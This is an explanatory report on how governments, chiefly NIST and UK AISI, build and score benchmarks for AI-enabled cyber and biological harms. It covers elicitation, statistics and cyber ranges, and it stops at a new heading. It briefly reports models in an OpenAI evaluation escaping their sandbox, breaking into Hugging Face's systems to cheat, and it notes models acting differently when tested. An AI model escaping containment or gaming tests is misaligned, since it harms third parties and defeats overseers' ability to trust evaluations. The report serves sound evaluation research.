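# Government-run AI evaluation: should grants or a standards agency such as NIST build the benchmarks for cyber and biological harms?

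## What a government AI testing programme produces, and who tests models now

In government-run AI evaluation, public bodies, or outside groups they pay or supervise, test AI models to find out whether the models could help someone do serious harm. The main concern is that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, could help people attack computer networks or make biological or chemical weapons. In the United States, the main body involved is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency, which has a small AI testing unit. The United Kingdom has a specialist body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models and also funds outside research.

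A government can write AI tests with its own staff, or pay universities, companies and non-profits to write them. It can also leave the writing to the market and only vouch for the people who do the testing. Which arrangement works best depends a good deal on what the government wants, because "AI testing" covers at least five different products.

### Guidance, benchmark, evaluation, standard, audit

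Take one question through all five: could a given model break into a company's computer network?

In January 2026 NIST released draft guidance, AI 800-2, for public comment on how to test language models with automated benchmarks. In the accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST said the draft was mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems. It has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. An organisation testing whether a model can break into computer networks could use the draft to decide what to measure and how to report it, but would have to find a network to attack elsewhere. NIST also concedes that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, and suggests that they may be most useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

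Other guidance, all of it voluntary, covers how developers should manage the dangers. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) include a draft on managing the risk that people will deliberately misuse a model. The trade site ExecutiveGov reported that in autumn 2026 NIST and two federal security agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their controls during training or testing.

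A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a team might build forty simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, where attacks harm nobody. In each one, the model starts with an ordinary employee's password and has to fetch a file from a guarded server. Its score is the share of the forty files it fetches within a set time. Testers can compare models' scores because every model faces the same networks under the same rule.

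Benchmarks become less useful over time through saturation and contamination. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. It is contaminated when a model's training data includes test items or answers, which rauses the model's score without raising its ability. The usual defence against contamination is a held-out test set, which the builder keeps from developers so that nobody can train a model on it.

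A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, which may be more than it usually does and more than its developer allows. Two teams can test the same model on the same forty networks and get very different scores if one gives it good hacking software and many attempts while the other gives it only a bare instruction. Testers use the term elicitation for bringing out a model's best performance with tools, prompts and a computing budget. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that without effective elicitation, testers risk significantly misjudging a model. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

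An evaluation doesn't have to use a benchmark. The same guide mentions red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards, the refusals and filters that stop it giving dangerous help. On the break-in question, a red team would try to talk the model out of refusing. The guide also mentions human uplift studies, which measure uplift, or how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they would have had, such as an internet search. An uplift study of the break-in question would give the model to half of a group of mediocre hackers and compare how often each half got in.

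A standard is an agreed document on how to do or measure something. NIST can issue guidance by itself, but a standard needs agreement among many parties. NIST describes the international standards it supports as voluntary and market-driven, and nobody has to follow a standard unless a law or contract requires it. The agency often contributes early text, which it calls "zero drafts". BABL AI's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Outline for AI Testing*, a post by an auditing firm, dates the start of the zero drafts pilot to March 2025. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, a NIST-convened group of outside organisations now helps to write these drafts, and NIST submits them to a standard-setting process led by the private sector. For tests of computer break-ins, a standard might specify what a laboratory has to report alongside the score (attempts, tools,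 hours), so that a buyer could compare two laboratories' results.

An audit is an outside party's check of a developer's claims or conduct against stated criteria. Suppose the developer announces that its model reached the guarded server in only two of the forty networks. The auditor checks whether the developer ran that test, whether it tested the model it sells, and whether it gave the model the tools a real attacker would have. An audit may involve no new testing, but it needs criteria and an auditor whom others have reason to trust. Accreditation, which is an authorised body's formal recognition that a laboratory or auditor is competent, is meant to provide that reason.

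Officials who support AI testing at NIST can have different products in mind. At a 2026 House hearing covered by MeriTalk, Representative Jay Obernolte called the model evaluations of NIST's testing unit essential to regulators. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that Congress should write the unit into law but argued that it should focus on standards. A unit focused on standards could publish good ones for years without finding out whether any particular model can break into a computer system.

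### Who does the testing

Developers test their own models before anyone else can. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cyber evaluations had escaped their isolated environment, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recounts the episode from OpenAI's preliminary report. Some models, then, can already break into computer systems, and tests still need to establish how often they succeed, against which defences and with how much human help. The episode also illustrates how self-testing works, in that OpenAI designed and ran the evaluation, lost control of it and wrote the preliminary account of what had gone wrong.

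Developers also bring in private evaluators. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both promoted such firms, but Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out that the companies can limit the evaluators' access and drop their evaluations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science expects outside evaluators to be short of resources often enough that it treats computing costs as a design problem. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

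Government bodies are the third group that tests models, and in the United States they work largely with developers' consent. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the agency's testing unit is responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The unit has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. It doesn't need permission to evaluate open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and in April 2026 it evaluated one, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The government gets access to closed, unreleased models through voluntary agreements with their developers.

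The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies in them, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. No American body does all three for AI. In the same article, Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also setting up internal evaluation systems and hiring their own evaluators. One answer is that a developer cannot dismiss a public tester's findings the way it can dismiss a contractor's, although under a voluntary agreement it can still decline to take part.

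### Why cyber and biological harms, and why public money

NIST tells its unit to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CSIS compares each harmful outcome to a gate of a certain height, and each would-be attacker to someone with a partly built ladder, to which AI may add rungs. To apply this comparison, a tester needs a threat model, which states who would cause the harm, by what steps, and which step AI would make easier.

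A model can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself. An intrusion happens entirely on computers, models train heavily on code because code is easy to check, and they can operate terminals and networks directly. In biology, a model can supply expertise but not a laboratory, materials or practised hands. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. These results are consistent if writing the protocol was never the hardest part for a beginner. They are less reassuring about someone who already has a laboratory but lacks a piece of knowledge. Models can do less to help someone build a nuclear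 weapon, because they cannot provide enriched uranium or centrifuges.

The economic argument for a government paying for the tests is that much of their benefit goes to people who don't pay for them. If a model helps somebody shut down a hospital's network, most of the damage falls on people who never bought the model, so a good warning is worth more to society than to the developer. The builder of a benchmark has a similar problem, because building the forty networks is expensive and few of those who benefit from the scores pay for them. An academic who keeps the test items private to prevent contamination also gives up much of the credit that comes from publishing them.

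In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) predicted that if governments did not monitor AI development, the private sector would fund its own measurement schemes, which would serve narrow commercial interests. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, still describes threat modelling as nascent and finds that benchmarks often miss important capabilities.

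However, there is no general shortage of benchmarks. Many are public, and developers have their own reasons to find out what their models can do. The argument for public money applies to one kind of test, which is tied to a specific threat, hard enough to separate the best models, kept private, and maintained after its first publication. That argument is plausible, but neither paper measures how large the shortage of such tests is, and government funding would not by itself improve a poor test.

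### Five ways to get a benchmark

A government can build the benchmark itself. NIST has the longest record of doing so, with hundreds of evaluations since it began testing automated fingerprint systems in the late 1960s. Its latest programme, reported in July 2026 in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, scores models on data their developers have not seen. It starts with models that handle images and text, and does not yet address cyber or biological harms.

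A government agency can buy a benchmark under contract or fund one by grant. With a contract, the agency specifies what the supplier must deliver and can set terms on ownership and secrecy. A grant supports work of public value but leaves the recipient much more freedom over what to build and whether to publish. NIST already pays outside bodies for AI work. It awarded $20 million to the non-profit MITRE Corporation to set up two centres, though their subjects are manufacturing and critical infrastructure.

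Under a research agreement, which is looser, a federal laboratory and an outside partner share staff, data or equipment, but the laboratory does not pay the partner. NIST's testing unit has signed one with OpenMined, a non-profit. The last option is for the government to build no tests itself and to accredit competent private groups that write and run them. This costs the public the least, but it depends on someone else building a test worth running.

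These routes are easy to combine. In the earliest detailed proposal, Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure in-house, while delegating other parts to third parties through grants or partnerships. They argued that keeping the core in-house would produce results that fit policymakers' needs, give the state people who understood the technology, and let it reuse the tools without depending on outsiders.

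### The early proposals, and a unit with three names

The dangers discussed in 2021 were milder. Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, now one of the leading frontier developers, used bias in facial recognition as their worked example. NIST had tested more than a hundred commercial facial recognition systems in 2019. They also mentioned software that could attack other software. They expected governments to examine only what an ordinary customer could buy, without privileged access to a company's internal work.

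In April 2023, Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* called on Congress to raise NIST's AI funding by $15 million over the 2023 level, partly to build shared testbeds. NIST had itself requested $5 million of that increase. The accompanying memo asked for 22 more posts, which would have doubled the AI staff. Clark told VentureBeat, for *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*, that the government could do this at once without "anything too wild". Anthropic had an interest, since its products would be among those tested and it listed a market for system certification among the benefits. By March 2025, the company was also proposing that NIST develop national security evaluations jointly with developers, and that testing before release become compulsory once models reached a set level of danger, according to Peter Wildeford's summary in the forum thread *Anthropic's submission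 to the White House's RFI on AI policy*.

The Biden administration created NIST's testing unit, the NIST centre, in 2023, between those two requests, and called it the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and officials said dropping "safety" reflected a shift towards innovation and standards. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

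The third name comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes the president as objecting that the technology is "not artificial". Under the full text, which Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, "SI" for now covers exactly what the existing statute defines as artificial intelligence. Agencies need not alter earlier regulations, contracts or grants.

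US government documents written since the order use "superintelligence" (SI) to mean any AI, however modest, although elsewhere the word usually means a machine far beyond human ability. *AI Test, Evaluation, Validation and Verification (TEVV)*, NIST's page on its testing work, now includes the fingerprint matchers of the late 1960s in the agency's history of measuring SI.

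## Turning a feared harm into a scored test

Officials who worry about AI-assisted attacks usually start with a scenario, such as a criminal gang using a model to shut down a hospital and demand a ransom. To turn this scenario into a benchmark score, a test designer makes seven choices. A mistake in an early choice invalidates the score, even if the team makes the rest carefully.

### Seven choices

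The designer starts with the threat model. Suppose the gang has five members, some money and little technical skill. It plans to buy a stolen employee password, use that employee's account to reach the servers that hold the patient records and their backups, encrypt both, and demand payment. The same score would mean something different if the attacker were a foreign intelligence service, which already employs people who can get through a hospital's network. A model that can also do it adds little to the danger from that service. A designer who tests for "cyberattacks in general" will probably average scores over a mixture of puzzles that doesn't match any attacker's plan.

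The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) came to a similar view after testing whether language models steered homebuyers by race. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other civil society groups signed, NFHA reported that the highest-stakes decisions come at the beginning, when evaluators define what to measure and why.

The designer then has to find the step that stops such gangs now. Stolen passwords are for sale, so the obstacle might be getting from one employee's account to the backups, which takes skill. But if the real obstacle is something else, such as collecting the ransom without getting caught, a model could score 100% on a test of network break-ins without causing any more hospitals to lose their records. The virus studies described earlier may be an example of this mismatch, if laboratory skill was what held the beginners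 back.

The designer next identifies the capability that would remove the obstacle, which here might be the ability to start from an ordinary account on an unfamiliar network, find weaknesses, and use them to reach a guarded server. In its July 2026 guide for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this the "measurement construct". It asks evaluators to define the construct precisely in advance, list what they leave out, and measure component skills separately. If a model has to read a network diagram from an image before it can start, a low score may only show that it reads images badly. The designer also has to decide how much human help to allow. A model that gets stuck once an hour would fail a test that allows no help, but five gang members could easily get it moving again each time.

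The tasks have to represent that capability. Multiple-choice questions about network security are easy to write and a computer can mark them, but a model may answer them correctly and still fail in a real network. The forty simulated networks from the earlier example represent the capability better. The International Network warns that deciding to automate marking pushes designers to test what a machine can score rather than what they wanted to know. Variety and difficulty matter too. If all forty networks share one weakness, a model that can exploit only that weakness gets full marks. If they are all too hard, every model scores zero, and the test gives no warning until a model has become very capable.

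The scoring rule can change the result more than the choice of model does. Suppose a model reaches the guarded server in 20% of its attempts on every network. Its average score is 20%. If a network counts as breached when at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If more than half of the ten must succeed, the expected score is below 1%. The one-success rule suits a gang that can try repeatedly without being noticed, while the average suits one that gets a single try at each hospital.

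A computer can check whether the model fetched a file, but it can't easily check a written attack plan, so teams often have another language model judge the answers. The International Network asks evaluators to compare a sample of the judge's marks with human ones. NFHA needed manual checks in its housing study to catch invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. It also faced the risk that a company would withdraw the judge model, which would interrupt the series of results. A model can also pass a test without solving the task, for instance by finding a solution file that somebody left in the test environment.

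Without a human baseline, nobody can say whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. The useful baseline is what the gang could do with software it can already download, and an uplift trial makes that comparison directly. A model that does worse than professional penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their networks, could still help a gang that has no such professional. A baseline from three volunteers, or from people who had an hour when the model had a day, can make the model look stronger or weaker than it is.

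The last choice is the threshold for action, the score at which someone acts, for example by delaying a release or demanding stronger safeguards. The designer should get agreement on it before the test. Otherwise a developer that wants to launch and an official who wants to look strict can each choose a threshold after seeing the model's score. The International Network counts preregistration, where researchers settle their objectives and methods before collecting data, as best practice in AI evaluation.

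### NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2

NIST's January 2026 draft covers the middle of this sequence, from the capability to the score. It has three stages. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), by The Box Commons, a small body that promotes safety credentials for AI agents, counts nine practices across them.

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes three stages of evaluation. In the first, evaluators write down how they will use the results, what capability they are measuring, and whether each benchmark measures it directly or by proxy. In the second, they design the test procedure, run it, track the results and look for bugs. Smith reports that NIST highlights internet access as an especially important setting, because a model with a browser may look up the answers. In the third, they estimate the uncertainty in the scores, share the details, and limit their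 claims to what the test covered.

According to Smith, NIST considers automated benchmarks most useful for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less useful for tasks that are subjective, changeable or involve a person working with the model. Fetching a file from a simulated network fits the first description fairly well, but testing whether five unskilled people get further with a model's help does not, because the people are part of what the test has to measure. NIST has begun separate guidance on measuring this kind of uplift, and on 24 November 2026 it asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

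No final version of AI 800-2 seems to have appeared by early December 2026, eight months after comments closed. The International Network's July guide still cites the draft and builds on it. The guide's agreement with the draft is weaker support than it looks, because the NIST centre founded the network. NIST also noted in February, in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of the centre's own efforts.

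The network's guide is also limited to helping outside evaluators use existing tests. It doesn't cover how to build new tests, run uplift studies or interpret results. It mostly leaves out AI agents, systems that use tools and work through long tasks by themselves, although a model breaking into a computer network would be working as an agent.

NIST has issued two other drafts that touch on the missing parts. AI 800-1, the misuse guidance, is for developers and reached its second draft in January 2025. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which NIST issued in August, describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. A health department worried about ransom attacks could use it to plan a test, but would have to supply its own threat model.

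### What commenters found missing

NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments it received on AI 800-2, so only those that commenters posted themselves are available, and they may not be typical.

The most detailed criticism is in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), where a group of researchers argued that evaluators measure accuracy and neglect reliability. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, giving each model every task five times. They divided reliability into four properties:

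- consistency, or whether the system gives the same result when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it copes with reworded instructions and faulty equipment
- predictability, or whether it can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety, or how much damage its failures do

Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while an overall measure of the first three properties improved only slightly. Two models with the same accuracy could also fail in different ways. One might fail the same tasks every time, so its owner could avoid using it for them, while the other failed different tasks in each run. The researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

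They call their findings preliminary, and the models they tested are now old. Their argument also applies more to a hospital buying an AI system than to an agency worried about a gang attacking hospitals. A hospital can't use an assistant that wrecks its records one time in ten, but a gang may be satisfied with a tool that fails on most attempts. Reliability matters to attackers mainly when a failed attempt exposes them. The agency still needs repeated runs, because it can't estimate from a single run how often at least one of ten attempts would succeed.

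The Princeton researchers also found that mistakes in an answer key distort some measures more than others. When a system confidently gives the right answer but the key is wrong, evaluators record the system as overconfident. After the team removed known grading errors from a customer service benchmark, predictability scores rose for almost every system.

The Box Commons objected that NIST treats evaluation as a one-time event. Developers update their models and the software around them, so a result from launch day may not describe the system six months later. The group wanted guidance on how often to retest and what should trigger it. The group has a stake in this, because regular retesting would create work for the credentialing schemes it promotes, but the gap it identified is real. NFHA asked NIST to recommend human review, red-teaming and field tests alongside benchmarks where the stakes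 are high.

### Elicitation, and why a weak attempt understates the danger

A low score can mean either that the model can't do the task or that the testers failed to elicit its ability to do it. A high score shows that the model can do the task, provided it didn't cheat and hadn't seen the answers. Weak elicitation therefore nearly always makes a model look safer than it is.

Suppose an agency has agreed to act if a model gets through ten of the forty networks. Its testers give the model a one-line instruction and half an hour per network. The model gets through four, so the agency clears it. A gang then gives the same model standard hacking software, a way to keep notes and a week to work, and it gets through twenty, twice the agency's threshold.

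Good elicitation is a series of experiments in which testers rewrite unclear instructions, add tools, allow more attempts, and raise the reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering). A model whose safeguards make it refuse to attack a network scores zero on that task even if it has the skill, and someone may later find a way round the refusal. Developers therefore often give the NIST centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

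Some causes of a low score are harder to spot. The company that hosts a model may run a compressed version that performs worse than the original. A model may also behave differently when something in the task suggests it is being tested. The International Network cautions that testers can't rule this out just because the model never mentions a test.

Elicitation can also go too far. If testers adjust their instructions until the model does well on forty particular test networks, the instructions may work only on those networks. The network's guide therefore suggests dividing the tasks into three groups: perhaps two to five tasks for first exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% kept out of sight until the final measurement. These rules of thumb are awkward for small benchmarks, because with forty networks testers would report a result from only eight to twelve.

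Testers comparing models should mark every model's output in the same way, but giving every model the same instructions can be unfair, because an instruction that suits one model may suit another badly. How far to standardise depends on what the test is for. A buyer may want to see how models perform under the same ordinary conditions. A security agency wants each model's best performance, and it should publish how much effort it made to get it, because a later team with more time or better tools may still get better results.

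### This benchmark, or all questions like it

Even a well-elicited score comes from a limited set of questions. NIST's statisticians address this problem in AI 800-3, which, unlike AI 800-2, is finished. That publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the benchmark might have included. The estimates of the two are nearly the same, but their margins of error differ.

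On a benchmark of 200 questions, a model might always get 100 right, always get 60 wrong, and get the other 40 right half the time. Its average score would be 100 + 20 = 120 right, or 60%.

For this benchmark alone, the only uncertainty comes from the 40 questions on which the model wavers. If *pᵢ* is the model's chance of answering question *i* correctly and *n* is the number of questions, the standard error of the score from one run is:

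√( Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) ) / *n* = √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 200 = 0.0158

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 3.1 percentage points, either way. The 160 questions that the model always or never gets right add nothing to its width, because another run would give the same results on them.

They do matter for the wider population of questions. A different set of 200 might have contained 110 that the model always gets right, or 90. The standard error is now the standard deviation of the individual results (1 for right, 0 for wrong) divided by the square root of *n*:

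√(0.6 × 0.4) / √200 = 0.490 / 14.14 = 0.0346

That gives an interval of 6.8 points either way, more than twice as wide.

Repeated runs help much less with the wider interval. The variance of the individual results, 0.24, has two parts. One part, 0.05, comes from the model's inconsistency on the same question, and the other, 0.19, comes from differences between questions. With *K* runs of every question, the standard error for the wider population is:

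√( (0.19 + 0.05/*K*) / *n* )

Repeating the test reduces only the 0.05. The 0.19 can be reduced only by adding questions, because asking the same 200 again gives no information about questions that aren't in the test.

| Test | Margin for this benchmark | Margin for all similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, one run | ±3.1 points | ±6.8 points |
| 200 questions, ten runs | ±1.0 | ±6.1 |
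| 200 questions, unlimited runs | 0 | ±6.0 |
| 800 questions of the same mix, one run | ±1.5 | ±3.4 |

Many evaluators report the standard deviation divided by √*n* without saying whether they mean the uncertainty in accuracy on the benchmark itself or in generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on questions of that kind. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of AI 800-3, the formula is valid for generalized accuracy but gives too wide an interval for the benchmark itself. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark while the evidence is too weak to say that either is better on similar questions. A tester who wants the narrower interval needs repeated runs, since a single run can't show which correct answers were lucky.

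Keller and colleagues recommend a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the analyst assumes that:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = ability of the AI model + easiness of the question

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which keeps the predicted chance between 0 and 1. The analyst estimates an ability for each AI model and treats the questions as random draws from a larger population, usually with a bell-shaped spread of easiness. Results from all the AI models help the analyst estimate how hard each question is.

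The paper tests the method on 22 frontier models and three general benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the ordinary averages, with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, some of which the analyst can check against the data. For example, if many of the questions are variants of one puzzle, an analysis that treats them as independent will give an interval that is too narrow.

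The method also provides information that an average hides. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. Experts who grade attack tasks from easy to hard could be wrong in the same way. In another comparison, models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Their results on the table problems varied less when the same question was repeated, but more from one question to the next. Adding questions would therefore be the best way to improve the estimate for the table problems, while repeated runs would help more for the logic problems.

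None of the three benchmarks covers cyber or biological harm, where tests often have far fewer items. If a model scores 60% in one run on forty networks, the margin of error for its score on similar networks is about 15 points either way. If the testers use thirty of the networks for tuning and report the score on the other ten, the margin is about 30 points. Both figures assume that the designer's networks are like a random sample of the ones attackers would face. The formulas in AI 800-3 also don't correct for a designer choosing the wrong obstacle or a tester giving up too early.

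### Why a score does not set its own threshold

Suppose the model gets through 24 of the 40 networks, or 60%. Whether the government should ask for a delay depends on facts the benchmark doesn't measure: how many gangs would use the model, what they could do without it, how much harm an attack causes, and how soon hospitals could fix their weaknesses. It also depends on the harm the delay would do, including to defenders who could have used the model to find those weaknesses first.

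As a rough calculation, a delay that costs $50 million is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $1 billion loss by more than five percentage points. A test score can help someone judge whether the reduction would be that large. But using a 60% score on simulated networks to estimate a reduction in real risk also requires judgement about attackers and hospitals, which more precise scoring doesn't provide.

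Matching human professionals on a test doesn't mark the point where misuse becomes dangerous. A model well below that level can be dangerous in the hands of people who had no professional to help them and can keep trying after many failures, while a model that equals professionals on undefended networks may fail as soon as someone is watching. Chemistry scores are also hard to translate into danger. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best models score roughly 67% on DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with the NIST centre. That score alone can't show whether the danger starts at 50%, at 90% or nowhere on the scale.

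Once a line exists, somebody must also decide what to do when a test can't show which side of it a model is on. The model in the 200-question test scored 60%, with a margin of 6.8 points, so the interval runs from about 53% to 67%. If the line is 65%, the government would act under a rule that requires action unless the evidence puts the model below the line, but the release would go ahead under a rule that allows action only when the evidence puts the model above it. The choice between these rules depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm would be worse.

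Commenters on AI 800-2 noticed that the draft leaves such decisions open. NFHA asked NIST to recommend what to do when an evaluation uncovers harm, and The Box Commons pointed out that a certificate needs a defined pass mark. NIST could publish a pass mark for cyber or chemical tests, but its guidance is voluntary, so a developer could still release a model that failed.

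## How cyber benchmarks are built, and what they miss

Cyberattacks are easier to turn into scored tests than most other harms. The target is a computer system, so testers can copy it, let a model attack the copy, and reset it for the next model. They can also hide a string of text, called a "flag", where only a successful attacker could read it. If the model submits the right string, a program records a success, so nobody has to judge how convincing its plan sounds.

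### Five kinds of test

Testers use five main kinds of cyber test, listed in this table from least to most realistic. The more realistic tests generally cost more to build.

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success | How testers score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | A question, often with a list of possible answers | The right answer | Share of questions correct |
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | A small system with a deliberate weakness | Finding the flag | Share of attempts that find it |
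| Known flaws in real software | A flawed version of a real program, often with a description of the flaw | A working exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to do something the program should prevent | All or nothing, or partial credit for stages on the way |
| Multi-step cyber ranges | A connection to a simulated network, and a goal | Completing the last step of the attack | Number of complete runs, and average number of steps |
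| Defended networks | The same, with monitoring software or defenders added | Reaching the goal before anyone stops the attack | Successes, and alarms set off |

UK AISI has moved down this list as models improved. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), the institute began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window, then moved to capture-the-flag puzzles, and later built simulated networks.

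Each capture-the-flag puzzle tests one skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a UK AISI suite of 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. Before April 2025 no model could complete any of the expert-level tasks. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at them. The easy tasks no longer separate the leading models, because every current frontier model had solved them by February 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

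Public puzzles have also become too easy for the best models. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes one set, Cybench, as widely adopted by AI companies. The best score on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Mythos Preview then became the first model to complete every task.

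Agencies can still use puzzles to learn about beginners. The research organisation RAND gave people hacking challenges and AI tools, and found no statistically significant uplift. Most participants struggled, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that researchers later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent, with simple instructions that contained no real cyber knowledge. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the full set cost less than $20. The later test may also have used better models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of letting the agent do the work. But an uplift study in which beginners do most of the work themselves could badly understate what they can do by delegating it.

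Tests built on known flaws use real software, but their scoring rules differ. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied the company's September 2026 model, describes two of them. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model receives the flawed source code, a description of the flaw, the later fix and some debugging tools. It gets five attempts at each flaw, and a program checks for 16 signs of progress. If any attempt takes full control, the model gets full credit for that flaw. Otherwise, its score is the share of the 16 signs that it produced across all five attempts.

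ExploitGym, which has 869 challenges, gives no partial credit. To pass a challenge, the model must retrieve a flag, and a second AI agent must confirm that the model used the intended flaw. Under ExploitBench's partial-credit scoring, a model that takes full control in 20 of the 41 cases and produces half the signs of progress in the other 21 would score (20 + 10.5) / 41, or 74%. The same performance would score 49% under an all-or-nothing rule.

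Automatic marking can fail too. OpenAI found that the public marking program for another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, could not reliably identify which flaw a model's submission had triggered, which limited the score any model could reach. The company added an AI agent to investigate the cause and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer.

### UK AISI's simulated networks

A puzzle that tests one skill can't show whether a model can carry out an attack with many steps. UK AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates it would take a person 20 hours. The model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords. In most of the recent tests, it could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models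 read and write.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. An earlier report had put GPT-5.5's count at 2 of 10.

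Ten attempts are too few to establish from success counts alone that the newer checkpoint was better. For 3 successes in 10, a 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, and for 6 in 10 it runs from about 26% to 88%. The average number of steps completed uses more of the evidence but doesn't show how often a model finishes. Ten runs that all stop after step 16 have the same average as five complete runs and five that never complete a step, although an attacker would much prefer the second model.

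The institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", tests whether a model can carry out a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the part involving ordinary office computers, so UK AISI warned against concluding from its failure that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint finished 3 of 10 attempts. A government that tests a model only once could easily miss such a change between versions with the same product name.

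Some sceptics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that they pointed to GPT-5.5, which did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. The similar scores are a good reason to doubt that Anthropic had a unique lead, but they aren't evidence that either model is weak.

### How fast the task length is growing

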